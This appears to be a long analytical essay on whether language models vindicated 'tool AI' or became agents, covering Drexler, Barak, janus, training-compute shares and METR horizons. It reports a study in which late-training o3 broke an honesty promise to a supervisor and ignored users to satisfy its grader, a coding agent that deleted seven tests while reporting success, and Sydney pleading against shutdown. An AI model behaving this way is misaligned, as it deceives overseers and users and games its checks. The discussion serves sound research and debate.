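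Like Armstrong's readers in 2012, Drexler distinguished what an adviser's plan would achieve if people followed it from what showing them the plan would achieve. He thought developers could optimise an adviser for the results of following its plans, so that it would gain nothing by manipulating the client. But he admitted that competition might still favour advisers with perversely appealing messages.

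Drexler also accepted only part of the critics' claim about competitive pressure. He agreed that competition would lead people to hand fast decisions to machines, and his examples, missile guidance and financial trading, resemble Gwern's drones and trading programs. He did not expect people to hand over strategic decisions, because these matter more and leave more time, and a system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options. He also thought the people in charge would want to stay in charge.

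Drexler still considered dangerous agents a risk. Services that can build almost any AI system can also build an AGI that rewrites itself and pursues open-ended goals. He saw no bright line between safe services and unsafe agents, and thought the dream of AGI was so widespread that somebody would probably realise it unless others actively prevented them. He hoped that highly capable services would come first, so that people could use them to prepare defences before a dangerous agent existed.

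### What he counted as confirmed

OpenAI published GPT-2 a month after the report came out. In 2023, with GPT-4 available, Drexler summarised most of the report's sections and commented on how each looked in light of language models.

Drexler thought several of his claims had held up well, including the claim that engineers can separate learning from acting. In 2019 he had pointed out that people call a child intelligent for learning quickly and an expert intelligent for performing well, and had argued that an AI system need not combine the two. Pretraining is an example, because the model acquires broad knowledge without carrying out any task in the world. Drexler wrote that this eased his concerns about reinforcement learning, because developers could use it to teach particular tasks, which seemed less hazardous to him than using it to teach general knowledge.

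Drexler had also expected AI to learn what people approve of from news, fiction, law and other records, and in 2023 he wrote that this had happened. A system that consults a model with this knowledge can work out that people would object to being made happy by forced brain surgery. Drexler's prediction was a good one, since Yudkowsky had listed understanding what users want among the unsolved parts of tool AI. But it only shows that AI systems can have this knowledge. A system can accurately predict that people would disapprove of an action and take it anyway, or use the prediction to hide what it does.

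The third thing Drexler got right was that AI would contribute to AI research as part of companies' research programmes. By 2023, developers were using language models to write training data for other models and to judge answers during reinforcement learning, but no model was rewriting itself. AI does much more of this research work in 2026, still within companies' programmes.

### What he conceded, and a new worry

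Drexler wrote that he had envisioned specialised systems providing specialised services. Instead, a single general technology could translate, summarise, hold a conversation, answer medical questions and write code. He took some comfort from how easily developers can adapt a general model to one job. But he accepted that language models "significantly (but not decisively)" undercut his 2019 argument that a general agent would be more complex than a collection of services because it would have to combine every ability in one system. Because of these models, he also thought general agents might be more directly accessible than he had believed, and he considered it likely that people would develop them.

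The last concession is the most serious. Drexler had expected dangerous agents, but only after people had used advanced services to prepare for them. If general agents are easier to build, people have less time to prepare, and the main reason for optimism in the 2019 report is weaker. His review doesn't address this. It omits a dozen sections, including those on defence, that he considered outside his focus or too broad and forward-looking to summarise.

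He also worried that language models could readily act out "worst-case agentic behaviors, regardless of rational considerations", because base models can imitate people of very different characters. In his 2018 talk, he had argued that an intelligent system would not recommend trying to take over the world because it would be too risky. The AI would have to overthrow the government of China, presumably at the first attempt, without knowing what surveillance or AI China had. That reassurance does not hold for a model playing a villain, which may continue the part whether or not the villain's plan is wise.

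Gwern had drawn a similar lesson from GPT-3's skill at playing agents. Drexler stated it more strongly, writing that a model becomes such a system by playing one. He still expected the main threat to come from irresponsible, power-seeking or malicious people.

### Which observation could have refuted the model?

Drexler's favourable verdict depends heavily on the word "abstract". His report described AI by what it does for clients and deliberately set aside how it is built, so surprises about how it is built cannot count against the abstract model. He called the model "fully generic" and "extraordinarily flexible", and thought it would fit an industry of many independent groups as well as one with a single dominant developer. Even an AGI agent would not contradict the model, since building agents is itself a service.

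In 2019 Drexler also cited a single translation network that passes fragments of a sentence to a few of its thousands of small "expert" networks, which had specialised during training. He took this as evidence that broad systems work by coordinating narrower ones. But if specialised parts inside one network count as evidence, then one all-purpose model could support his view as well as a thousand separate programs could. Gwern's case for agents has the same weakness where he counts attention inside a network as a kind of action.

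Some of the report's claims, however, are specific enough to be proved wrong. One is that AI will advance through automated research rather than through an agent that improves itself. Drexler would have been wrong if a self-rewriting program had pulled far ahead of the rest of the industry, and many people in the debates he was answering took that possibility seriously. He deserves credit on this point, because no such program has appeared, and Yudkowsky himself conceded in 2021 that AI had gained a great deal of ability without self-improvement.

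Drexler's doubts that one system could learn everything have held up badly. In the report, he found it hard to imagine what it would mean for a single system to generalise across all human knowledge. At the 2018 talk, somebody asked whether a system combining general learning with universal competence would be more useful. Drexler replied that training one system on everything, with a single measure of success, was not a coherent idea. He asked what reward could cover organic chemistry, ancient Greek and the movements of tennis-playing robots.

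Most of the answer lies in how language models are pretrained. They are trained on a single measure, the error in predicting the next token, and can reduce it by learning chemistry or Greek, as long as both appear in the text. Physical skills such as tennis are harder to learn this way. Drexler had been thinking of reinforcement learning, in which somebody must decide what to reward. Gwern, on the other side of the debate, had also expected general ability to come from rewards.

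A third claim, that AGI agents offer "no compelling value" over services, is harder to judge. Drexler used "AGI agent" to mean a system that modifies itself and pursues broad goals in the world. Companies now compete to sell general agents, but a customer can give such an agent a limited job, which it can do without rewriting itself. Drexler can therefore count it as a service. His claim holds on that reading, but we learn little from it about the agents people buy.

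### Barnett and foundation models

Matthew Barnett, who writes about AI forecasting, also revisited the report in 2023. He still agreed with much of it but thought it had missed foundation models. Developers train these large models once on very broad data, then adapt them to many jobs by fine-tuning, a further round of training that needs far less computing power than the first.

Barnett had the impression from the report that companies would train a separate model from scratch for each task, starting with the cheapest, though he allowed that Drexler might not have meant this. This approach might make sense when training is cheap, but it is extremely wasteful if a model needs 10²⁵ arithmetic operations of training to perform adequately.

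He illustrated the difference with invented prices. Suppose it costs $1 trillion to automate any one task separately. Automating n tasks then costs n trillion dollars, and companies will work through them slowly. Now suppose a general model costs $999 billion and each adaptation costs $1 billion. The total in billions of dollars is

999 + n.

The first task costs $1 trillion by either method, but a hundred tasks cost $100 trillion by the first and about $1.1 trillion by the second. Companies would go quickly from automating almost nothing to automating almost everything. Barnett added that generality comes in degrees, since GPT-4 was more general than GPT-3, which was more general than GPT-2. He therefore left open how sudden the change would be.

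Foundation models also affect safety, because a flaw in one base model could turn up in systems throughout the economy. Only a few firms can afford to train the best ones, and most important AI systems will descend from a handful of them. Barnett thought this concentration might roughly make up for the risk, because a few firms are easier to control than many. He expected some specialisation to survive because general models cost more to run. A company might want a small, cheap model for translation but the most general model available to act as chief executive.

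Barnett saw this as an update to the AI services model, not a refutation. One commenter thought that even calling it an update misread Drexler, who had once said he could easily imagine the whole ecosystem of services on one floor of DeepMind's building. Drexler's report supports the commenter, since it explicitly allows for strong centralisation. It is a bigger problem for Drexler that the services share a common ancestor, because his safety checks need components that fail in different ways.

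### One AI or millions?

Barnett credited Drexler with predicting millions of AIs where others had predicted one huge system that acts as a unit. Another commenter called this false, arguing that nobody had denied that an AGI could copy itself, and that Yudkowsky had expected it to. The commenter wrote that the millions of copies of GPT-4 had the same memories, nearly the same values and no rival factions. Drexler had described separate services that people could combine like products and businesses, but according to the commenter, three big labs with three big models had arrived instead.

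Barnett replied that GPT-4 was a bounded service, that its values depended partly on its instructions, and that it did not plot with its copies to achieve long-term goals. He added that general models could do specialised work, just as human assistants can be generalists in an economy full of specialised jobs. The commenter answered that selling GPT-4 as a service was a business decision and weak evidence about its nature, and that companies were moving towards agents. They discussed settling the matter with forecasts, perhaps with a bet.

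Much of this dispute is about how to count AI systems. In 2023 there were a handful of leading models and millions of running copies. Drexler's safety argument depends on how many systems would make *different* mistakes, because a system that shares the blind spots or aims of the one it checks is a poor safeguard. In 2019 he mentioned the objection that very advanced agents would become so alike that nobody could rely on their independence. In 2023 he answered that developers can make models differ through training and instructions, and need not let them communicate or keep lasting memories. Developers can do this, but whether they will depends on what customers want and what it costs.

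A third commenter asked who would find uses for all these services. If a general AI does it, the result is hard to tell apart from one AI planning the economy. If the company that built the AI does it, that company has to become enormous. If ordinary businesses do it, as the original model assumed, some of them will tell their AI to make money by itself, and people were already trying this with GPT-4. The commenter imagined Drexler replying that most such agents would earn little, because a million others would be trying the same thing. But this would not help much in areas such as fraud, if AI helped criminals more than it helped banks.

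### Later essays and the agent teams of 2026

Drexler has since set out his views in online essays. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, a retrospective on 27 articles written over two years, he called intelligence "a resource, not an entity". He argued that people can steer even superintelligent abilities through structured workflows, without autonomous agents with their own agendas. In *The Platform*, he divided such work into stages from design to deployment and later adaptation, and argued that AI could eventually speed up each one.

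In *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, Drexler (2025) argued that people expect AI to have a drive to survive because every intelligence they know evolved, and evolution favoured creatures that tried to survive. This is a good reason not to assume that every AI wants to preserve itself, but it is less reassuring about language models, which learned from the writing of humans, who do want to survive. Drexler made the same point in 2023 when he warned about models that act out dangerous roles.

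These essays are harder to test than the 2019 report. One commenter complained of "vague big metaphors that fail to explain anything mechanistically", and *how and why to read drexler on ai*, written by someone who has admired Drexler's work for more than a decade, says the work can be frustrating. It lists questions on which Drexler has little to offer, including when people would want agents even though other powerful systems exist, and what happens if only a few companies can afford the largest models. Barnett and his commenters had raised both in 2023.

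In January 2026 Import AI (2026), the newsletter of Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, praised Drexler for forecasting before ChatGPT that people would first meet truly powerful AI as a set of improving services and not as one inscrutable, independent agent. This is a fair description of chatbots. But the title of that issue was "My agents are working. Are yours?", and two weeks later Clark (2026), in *Import AI 443*, described parts of the internet filling up with AI systems that run social media accounts and talk to one another.

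Companies now also sell teams of agents that divide a job among themselves. To a customer, this looks much like Drexler's AI services model. The customer sets the task and pays for it, one agent may assign parts of it to others, and different teams serve people with different aims. The arrangement doesn't require a single AI with its own plan for the world.

The teams' inner workings look more like what his opponents described. The members may all be copies of one general model with different instructions, so dividing the work among them doesn't necessarily give them the independence that Drexler's checks need. The agents also carry out work as well as propose it, and as they take on longer jobs, the limits on time and resources that he relied on loosen. The two views differ most on what happens when one member of a team starts to misbehave. Drexler's model implies that the others can catch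 it because they have different roles and no shared aim, while his opponents' model implies that the others are likely to make the same mistake or go along with it.

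## Does learning from text prediction count in favour of tool AI?

Learning from text prediction supports Karnofsky's claim that an AI can be generally capable without being an agent, but it supports his other claims much less. The case looked strongest in the first years after GPT-3, when developers used nearly all their training computation for prediction. They have since added a lot of reinforcement learning, which has made models more capable. In at least one OpenAI training run, it also made a model more likely to do whatever it predicted would score well.

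### The argument for vindication

The best argument that language models vindicate tool AI has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Language models got their general abilities from pretraining, in which they only predicted text.
2. A system that only predicts text doesn't pursue anything in the world.
3. An AI can therefore have general abilities without being an agent.

GPT-3 is the main evidence for the first premise, because pretraining was its only training. The second premise relies on the fact that pretraining never rewards a model for influencing a reader or obtaining more computers.

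The second premise is weaker than the first. Training selects for good predictions, however the model produces them. A model might learn to plan if planning helped it predict the writing of people who plan. But GPT-3 showed no sign of using such plans for purposes of its own.

One example is enough to show that something is possible, so the conclusion would stand even if every later model were an agent. But GPT-3 is an example only for abilities at its own level. Yudkowsky was worried about an AI that could design technology no human could design, and someone who thinks agency becomes necessary somewhere between GPT-3 and that AI can accept both premises. Alexander extended the reasoning to unlimited ability with his perfect text predictor, but only under assumptions that no real training satisfies.

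The argument is not about what developers will build, so it supports neither the default claim nor the pressure claim. A company that owns an excellent predictor can still turn it into an agent. If anything, the argument weakens the transparency claim, because pretraining produced general ability without making it any easier to see how a model reaches an answer. It partly supports the safety claim. A pure predictor gains nothing by deceiving its reader, but it will write the rest of a swindler's letter if given the opening.

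### Barak's intelligence forklift

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, developed a version of this argument in 2023. He called a pretrained model an "intelligence forklift" because it supplies most of the capability, while a light "adapter" on top turns it into a chatbot or an agent. His example was a share-trading agent built on GPT-4. He estimated that the pretrained model would account for 99.9% of the computation that went into the agent, and the adapter (fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback and written instructions) for the other 0.1%.

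Barak held that a model's intelligence grows with the computation and data used to train it. Pretraining can use enormous amounts of both, because existing text supplies the right answer at every token. He pointed out that a model can't be adjusted 3.6 trillion times if it has to take an action and wait for a reward each time. If intelligence does grow with computation, most of it should therefore come from predicting a fixed collection of data.

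Barak granted that people can build agents and that agents are useful. He did not predict that companies would stop at tools, and he did not claim that tools alone would bring the same economic benefits or that a human must always stay in the loop. Gwern had treated tools and agents as competitors, but Barak expected them to specialise, with large predictors supplying the intelligence that agents use. He added that this would not solve the problem of making AI safe, though it would change what the problems and solutions look like.

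Daniel Kokotajlo, who then worked at OpenAI, told Barak in the comments that he was "preaching to the choir" if he only meant that pretrained models are predictors. Kokotajlo thought Barak's claim about where the intelligence comes from was less interesting or less true than Barak believed, depending on what Barak wanted to conclude from it. He argued that, in practice, the main ways of making an AI intelligent also make it agentic. A network that learns to do many difficult tasks becomes good at pursuing goals and learns a good deal about the world in the process.

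Kokotajlo accepted that text prediction is mostly an exception for now, but he thought unlimited training on prediction would eventually produce agency as well, especially if the text recorded the actions of earlier versions of the same model. He also made the critics' usual point that a predictor is easy to turn into an agent and that competition encourages people to do it. Another reader agreed that the world could contain tools more intelligent than its agents, but only "temporarily".

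Part of the discussion was about whether intelligence and agency are independent. Kokotajlo replied that it depends on what "independent" means. He saw no contradiction in an AI having a lot of one and little of the other, but he thought the two go together in practice. A reader objected that ant colonies wage war and choose new homes although no single ant is clever. Kokotajlo answered that the correlation is positive if one counts everything, including rocks, which have neither property. The correlation therefore depends on which things one counts, so it is weak evidence about future AI. The vindication argument only needs intelligence and agency to be logically independent, and Kokotajlo conceded that they are.

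Barak's figure of 99.9% is also weaker evidence about agency than about intelligence, because it measures where the computation went. If developers can teach a model to pursue goals with the remaining 0.1%, the finished product is an agent. Kokotajlo's remark about text from earlier versions has become more relevant since 2023. Gwern suggested in 2025 that developers could train each model on the successful solutions of the one before. The new model would still be predicting text, but the text would record an AI working towards a result.

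### Neither tool, oracle nor agent

Barak assumed that a pretrained model is a kind of tool. The pseudonymous writer janus had disputed this in *Simulators*, a September 2022 essay about base models, which compared a base model to the laws of physics. Those laws govern how people with goals behave, but have no goals themselves. A base model likewise determines how a text continues, and the people in the text may have goals that the model does not have. If someone gives it the first half of a conversation between a doctor and a patient, it continues both parts.

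On this view, a base model isn't an agent, because it doesn't try to bring anything about, not even text that is easier to predict. It isn't an oracle either, because it gives the likely continuation rather than the true answer. After a series of poor answers to exam questions, it will probably give another poor answer, even if a different opening would have led it to the right one. Nor is it a tool for a particular job, because the same model will help with a task or move on to something else depending on the preceding text. It can, however, imitate a tool, an oracle or an agent.

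Karnofsky's two instruction sets fit a base model badly because both begin with a search for the best action, which a base model doesn't perform. The 2012 categories also assume that a system either has goals or lacks them, but with a base model that question applies separately to the model and to the character it is writing. Karnofsky trusted a tool because it has no goals. This may be true of the model, but the user reads the character's words, and a different prompt can replace an honest character with a dishonest one.

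His distinction between displaying output and executing it still works for a complete product. A base model whose text only appears on a screen is in the first category, and the same model in a scaffold that runs its commands is in the second. janus's account mainly undermines the reason for trusting the displayed text. It is also less accurate for the products most people use, because developers train these to write almost always as one character, a helpful assistant, and then use reinforcement learning to select for results.

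### A predictor at the core of an agent

Seth Herd, who wrote *AGI isn't just a technology*, took a position between Barak's and Gwern's. In another discussion on LessWrong, he called predictors "vastly safer than goal-directed systems" but expected people to turn them into agents anyway. He still thought that building an agent around a predictor would remove a huge obstacle to alignment, the work of making an AI's goals match what people intend. He expected such agents to be easier to align than any other realistic design for the first AGI.

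One reason is that developers can tell such an agent its goal in ordinary language. Herd acknowledged that a language model sometimes behaves as if it had preferences, because it simulates a character as it predicts the next word. He thought these preferences should be small relative to everything else the model predicts, unless someone prompts it to stay in one character for a whole task.

Another participant replied that anyone who can build well-behaved agents can probably use the same methods to build badly behaved ones, whether or not the agents contain predictors. The participant thought this was true of alignment research in general, and so hardly an objection to this branch of it. Herd agreed. He had brought up the pressure to build agents because he considers it inevitable, not to argue against working on predictors.

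Karnofsky relied for safety on a person outside the AI who reads its answer and decides what to do, whereas Herd relies on the AI's internal workings, which could still help after competition has removed the person. But his proviso is difficult to meet, because an agent that spends many hours on one job plays the same character throughout, that of an assistant trying to finish the job. His argument also assumes that later training leaves the predictor largely unchanged, which was easier to defend when later training was a thousandth of total training.

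### How much of the training is still prediction?

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, described a very different balance when it released Grok 4 in July 2025. As Palazzolo reported in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*, xAI said it had used ten times as much computation on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as for Grok 3. It did this on a cluster of 200,000 specialised chips and "at pretraining scale", according to Quantum Zeitgeist's *xAI Launches Grok 4 to Enhance Reasoning and Multimodal Understanding*. In a LessWrong discussion, *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, one participant estimated that reinforcement learning had almost caught up with pretraining for Grok 4 and possibly for GPT-5.

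If reinforcement learning uses r times as much computation as pretraining, its share of the two stages together is

r / (1 + r).

In Barak's example, r was at most about 0.001, a share of 0.1%. If the stages were equal for Grok 4, r was 1 and the share was 50%. If Grok 3 had the same amount of pretraining, its share was about 9%. These figures are rough because AI companies rarely publish the split, and the estimate for GPT-5 is an outsider's guess. Even so, Barak's figure of 99.9% no longer describes some of the leading models.

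If reinforcement learning uses half the computation, it does not necessarily account for half of what a model learns. In reinforcement learning, a model may write thousands of tokens and get a single score for all of them, whereas pretraining corrects it at every token. So a model probably still gets most of its knowledge from prediction. But a little learning of the right kind can greatly change what the model does with that knowledge, and the amount of computation does not measure that change.

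Companies' own records give a better idea. Pretraining loss is a model's average error when it predicts text it has not seen. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning stage. If two models have the same loss but different abilities, something other than better pretraining must explain the difference. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) and Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* give several such comparisons, with scores from an Anthropic index that combines different capability tests.

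| Models | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o3 | Roughly equal | 127 and 149 |
| GPT-4.5 and o3 | GPT-4.5 predicts text better | 137 and 149 |
| Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet | Nearly equal | 130, 133 and 140 |

GPT-4.5, which had better pretraining, scored 10 points more than GPT-4o. o3 scored 22 points more than GPT-4o with hardly any improvement in pretraining, and Lorica attributes much of this gain to reinforcement learning. The tests used different settings, so small differences in score mean little, but o3's 22-point gain is large.

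Reinforcement learning doesn't account for all of the progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* notes that, within the same few months, developers used more reinforcement learning, models began to write out their reasoning before answering, and companies let them use more computation on each answer. Progress sped up at about that time on most of Epoch AI's measures, but not on a set of machine-learning problems on which models get only five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers had not aimed their reinforcement learning at that kind of problem. If so, some of the gains were narrower than those from pretraining, as one would expect from Barak's picture of a thin adapter.

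OpenAI then published figures that made pretraining look important again. In November 2026 its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most other methods in modern AI are "harnessing" intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large dataset. His view is close to Barak's forklift comparison, and he can see how OpenAI's models are built. He also said the process that produces the predictor is less interpretable than other techniques, which does not support the transparency claim.

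Pachocki released the loss, or prediction error, of OpenAI's base models on a fixed sample of the company's own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) of METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, fitted two straight lines to the figures for 13 models since GPT-3.5 in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026, and then by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. If the loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability a model gave to the correct next token, that probability typically rose by about 2% a year at first and about 17% afterwards.

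A Swedish news article, Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), reports that METR puts the change at four to ten times, depending on how one draws the lines. The cause is also uncertain. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user gw argued that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years and then caught up all at once, so the sudden bend mostly reflects one company's history. Techkoll reports that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly, perhaps because it had kept falling before then.

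The slow progress in pretraining before 2026 matters as much to the tool AI debate as the fast progress after it. Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on his blog Don't Worry About the Vase, that GPT-5.2's pretraining was barely better than that of GPT-4, a model almost three years older. He concluded that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from training after pretraining and from the shift to models that reason at length. Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3.

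The faster fall in loss also did not bring a matching jump in general ability. Techkoll reports that two broad capability indexes, one from Epoch AI and one from METR, show no break in trend in early 2026. In a research note of 5 December, three METR researchers suggested that models also differ in how well they use many tokens of output, for example when reasoning through a problem. Progress in that skill can raise test scores while loss hardly changes, and OpenAI's models have differed over time in how much of their ability comes from this skill and how much from lower loss. The researchers offered this only as a possible explanation.

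The first premise of the vindication argument therefore needs to specify which models it covers. Prediction alone gave GPT-3 its general abilities, and it still appears to supply most of what later models know, but it does not account for all the abilities of the models that followed o1. A defender of tool AI can correctly reply that reinforcement learning is not the same as agency in Karnofsky's sense, since a model that learned by trial and reward to solve mathematics problems may still only display solutions. So the possibility claim survives the change in training better than the argument from passive prediction does. The safety claim is more vulnerable, because it was about motives, and rewards can give a model something that works like a motive.

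### What reinforcement learning did to o3

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) examined how this happens in a real model. The team, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, took versions of o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run that was meant to improve its capabilities and included no safety training. They wanted to know whether o3 had learned to do what people want or to get high scores from its grader, the automatic process that evaluates its work. These are hard to tell apart because they lead to the same behaviour whenever the grader rewards what people want.

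The researchers made the grader's and users' preferences conflict by changing what the model believed about them. They trained two copies of the same version on invented memos, articles and other documents, about 20 million tokens each. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers a certain style of code and users prefer the opposite, while in the other's these preferences are reversed. The documents described only these preferences, not how any AI behaves, so the copies could not just imitate an example. The researchers kept the preferences out of the model's instructions because a capable model might recognise a test and act accordingly.

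They chose matters of taste, such as single or double quotation marks, where no answer is better. Write R(grader f, users g) for the proportion of programs in style f when the model believes that the grader prefers f and the users prefer the opposite style, g. The measure is then

R(grader f, users g) − R(grader g, users f).

A positive result means the model sides with the grader. The researchers compared odds instead of proportions when they averaged across tasks, so that a style the model almost always or almost never uses would not hide an effect.

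The method needed a conflict between two parties. In early trials, the researchers described only one party's preference, and the models inferred that everyone else shared it. The researchers then tested the improved method on three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, each trained to please either the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party every time.

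Across 14 sets of coding tasks, o3 increasingly sided with the grader as training went on. Its choices between other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed little. The researchers also set up a test in which the model could complete its task only by breaking an explicit promise of honesty to a supervisor.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completing the task | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
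|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The belief about doubled the early version's odds of breaking its promise and multiplied the late version's odds by nearly 70. The late version broke the promise at close to the 87% rate even before it had read any of the documents, so learning that the grader rewards task completion changed little. Most of the difference came from learning that the grader rewards honesty, which made the model keep its promise. The late version's honesty therefore depended largely on what it had learned would score well.

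Training that rewarded cheating made the tendency much stronger. Højmark and colleagues also tested a version of gpt-oss-120b that others had trained to cheat on tests. Its average shift towards the grader's preference was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the ordinary model.

Karnofsky's safety claim was that a tool has no motive to deceive. Late in its training, o3 had something close enough to a motive, since it was more willing to mislead a supervisor when it expected more reward. Taking away its ability to act would not remove that tendency. In one transcript, which the researchers chose as an illustration, a user asks for an odd number, but information attached to the request shows that a grader rewards even ones. The model ignores the user's request in order to satisfy the grader, and it can do this just by displaying the wrong answer.

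The result also weakens Herd's hope, because o3 is built on a predictor and the tendency grew anyway. It doesn't refute that hope, because the run had no safety training, the tests mostly involved programming, and a model may consider graders on coding tasks but not in conversation. Højmark and colleagues also say they cannot rule out that some feature of the invented documents favoured one party over another.

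They also did not report a measurement of a model straight after pretraining, which would be the closest test of the original claim. The early version of o3 had already had some reinforcement learning, and its much smaller gap is consistent with Karnofsky's remark in July 2025 that a model trained only to predict text would have basically no reason to want power. But if the safety claim holds only for language models that are pure predictors, it covers only models that developers now treat as a starting point for further training.

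## Have language models become agents, as the critics predicted?

In April 2023, Ben West asked on two web forums which side of the 2012 dispute had turned out to be right. One of the first people to answer said both sides had been fairly wrong, because language models were general but surprisingly passive. That answer is now out of date, because the leading AI companies sell agents that carry out long tasks without a person approving each step. The critics were therefore right about where development was heading. There is less evidence on whether these agents pursue anything beyond the tasks people give them.

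### The verdicts of April 2023

Less than a month after GPT-4's release, West posted *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?* on LessWrong and on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site about how to do the most good. People on Twitter were saying that nobody should trust Yudkowsky because he had made bad predictions, and West wanted to check one dispute in which both sides had taken a definite position. He also wanted to know whether plans for making AI safe could rely on it being more like a tool.

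JP Addison judged both sides "fairly wrong". Single AI systems had become useful for far more things than Karnofsky's side would have predicted, but they were also "extremely non-agentic". This surprised Addison, who would have expected such general ability to require agency. He was tempted to call the contest a draw, but then he reread Karnofsky and noticed that he had argued rather narrowly in 2012 that AI need not be an agent, which fitted the AI of 2023. Addison still thought that AIs would probably become agents later.

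Addison was slightly unfair to Karnofsky, who was writing about AGI and so assumed that the systems would be general. The complaint about generality applies better to Drexler, because Drexler had expected specialised systems.

Another user, Habryka, doubted that the models were so passive, since they predict what humans write and humans are pretty agentic. Many people had chatted with Sydney, the persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, and it had tried to talk them out of shutting it down. Addison replied that this was agentic relative to a rock, but well below what he would expect from an AI that can pass the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. He had the impression that ARC Evals, the testing group that later became METR, had to "coax and prod" GPT-4 into steps it should have taken by itself. Addison had the better evidence, because the testers were watching what GPT-4 did when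 it had a task and some means of acting. Sydney's pleas were text, and a model trained on many stories about threatened machines can write such pleas whether or not it is aiming at survival.

RobertM thought the distinction was confused, and so wasn't sure how to score the predictions. In his view, the danger lies in answers good enough to let somebody steer the future towards a narrow target. If training produces a system that beats people at making such plans, it "approximately doesn't matter" whether the system can also act. This is close to what Yudkowsky told Ngo in 2021, and both arguments are limited to planners much better than any human. The ability to act has obviously mattered for the models people have used since 2023, since a chatbot that only displays text can't delete a user's files, though it can give bad advice about them.

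Daniel Kokotajlo, who argued with Barak about text prediction later that year, was the most definite. He wrote that AI development was clearly heading by default towards the sort of agents that Yudkowsky's institute had worried about, and that people would have to coordinate to avoid building them. He also said what would prove him wrong.

### Soares's broom

On LessWrong, one reply to *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?* compared ChatGPT with a story that Nate Soares had told in a 2017 talk. In Disney's *Fantasia*, Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron with water, and the broom floods the room. Soares imagined programming the broom to maximize its expected score, where the score is 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is not. The expected score is then the probability that the cauldron is full.

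The score leaves out everything else Mickey cares about, such as a dry floor. The broom also never has a reason to stop, because an extra bucket that raises the probability from 99.9% to 99.99% is still an improvement. If the broom is clever enough to see that it will score less when somebody switches it off, it has a reason to prevent that. Soares wanted an off switch that people could always use, that the system had no incentive to press or block, and that the system would take care not to break. He said nobody had found a way to get all three properties.

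The commenter asked whether anyone doubted that a robot controlled by a language model could soon fill a cauldron on request, without flooding the room, and stop when told to. ChatGPT already interpreted most requests with a good deal of common sense. Soares had presented the cauldron story as showing how hard it is to point any generally intelligent system, not just a superintelligent one, at a common-sense goal. If Soares was right, the commenter argued, GPT-4 should have been making many silly, over-literal mistakes, and mostly it wasn't. The commenter still took deception and power-seeking seriously.

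Another reader attributed ChatGPT's good sense to pretraining, arguing that a model that has learned how people use language will take "fill the cauldron" as a request to make it reasonably full, not to be as certain as possible that it is full. A dissenter wrote that none of this would matter if somebody trained a "hyperdesperate superplanning simplewanter", which would behave much like the broom.

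The mathematics of the story is sound, but it describes a system that maximises a score, and ChatGPT does not work that way. The story misled people about what developers would build first. Later agents have made related mistakes, however. *45 Thoughts About Agents*, an early 2026 essay by a programmer with decades of experience, describes telling an agent to change some code and make sure all the tests passed. The agent reported success, but a passing remark in its output revealed that it had removed seven tests that could not be adapted to the new code. Another time, the programmer pointed out that one part of a web page looked wrong in a phone's dark mode, and the agent tried to stop the whole page from using dark mode.

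Soares's broom does far too much and this agent did too little, but both met a measure of success while missing the point of the request. The agent evidently understood English, so a better understanding of language would not have helped. The essay attributes such mistakes to training that makes agents so goal-oriented that they struggle to keep track of more than one goal. The commenter's confidence was therefore justified for the chatbots of 2023, but less so for the agents that followed.

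### Kokotajlo's five-year test

On 10 April 2023, Kokotajlo wrote that he would count himself "very wrong and very surprised" if four things were all true in five years' time:

1. The most advanced systems were still "basically autocomplete".
2. They could not take a long series of actions, reacting to the result of each, with humans out of the loop.
3. They could not do online learning, meaning learning from experience while in use.
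4. None of this was because people had coordinated to slow progress towards agents.

The deadline is April 2028, but he is very wrong only if all four conditions hold. The second has already clearly failed, so he cannot be very wrong.

At first, language models did not seem to be becoming agents. AutoGPT, a program released about a week before West asked his question, ran GPT-4 in a loop and let it choose its own steps towards a goal the user typed in. It attracted a great deal of interest but often repeated itself or lost track of its task. A defender of the argument for agents replied at the time that the failure of one quick public attempt was a poor reason to expect later ones to fail.

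The successful attempts had better scaffolds, but they also used models trained for the work. *45 Thoughts About Agents* links the change to the first reasoning model, which it describes as "roughly, the first model trained as an agent". The essay puts a tipping point at Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025. Before that, coding agents were useful but made plenty of mistakes, and users needed expertise to get reliable work from them. Afterwards, people with no technical training could build serious applications, and the author could work without looking at the code.

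METR's measurements give the best record of this progress. METR has AI agents attempt tasks, mostly in software, that skilled people have also done, and treats the time people needed as the measure of difficulty. It then fits a curve to each model's successes and failures. If a task takes people time t, the fitted probability that the model succeeds is

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer, and h is the model's time horizon. When t equals h, the probability is one half. A horizon of two hours therefore means that the model completes about half of the tasks that take people two hours. It does not mean that the model works for two hours, and the model may finish much sooner.

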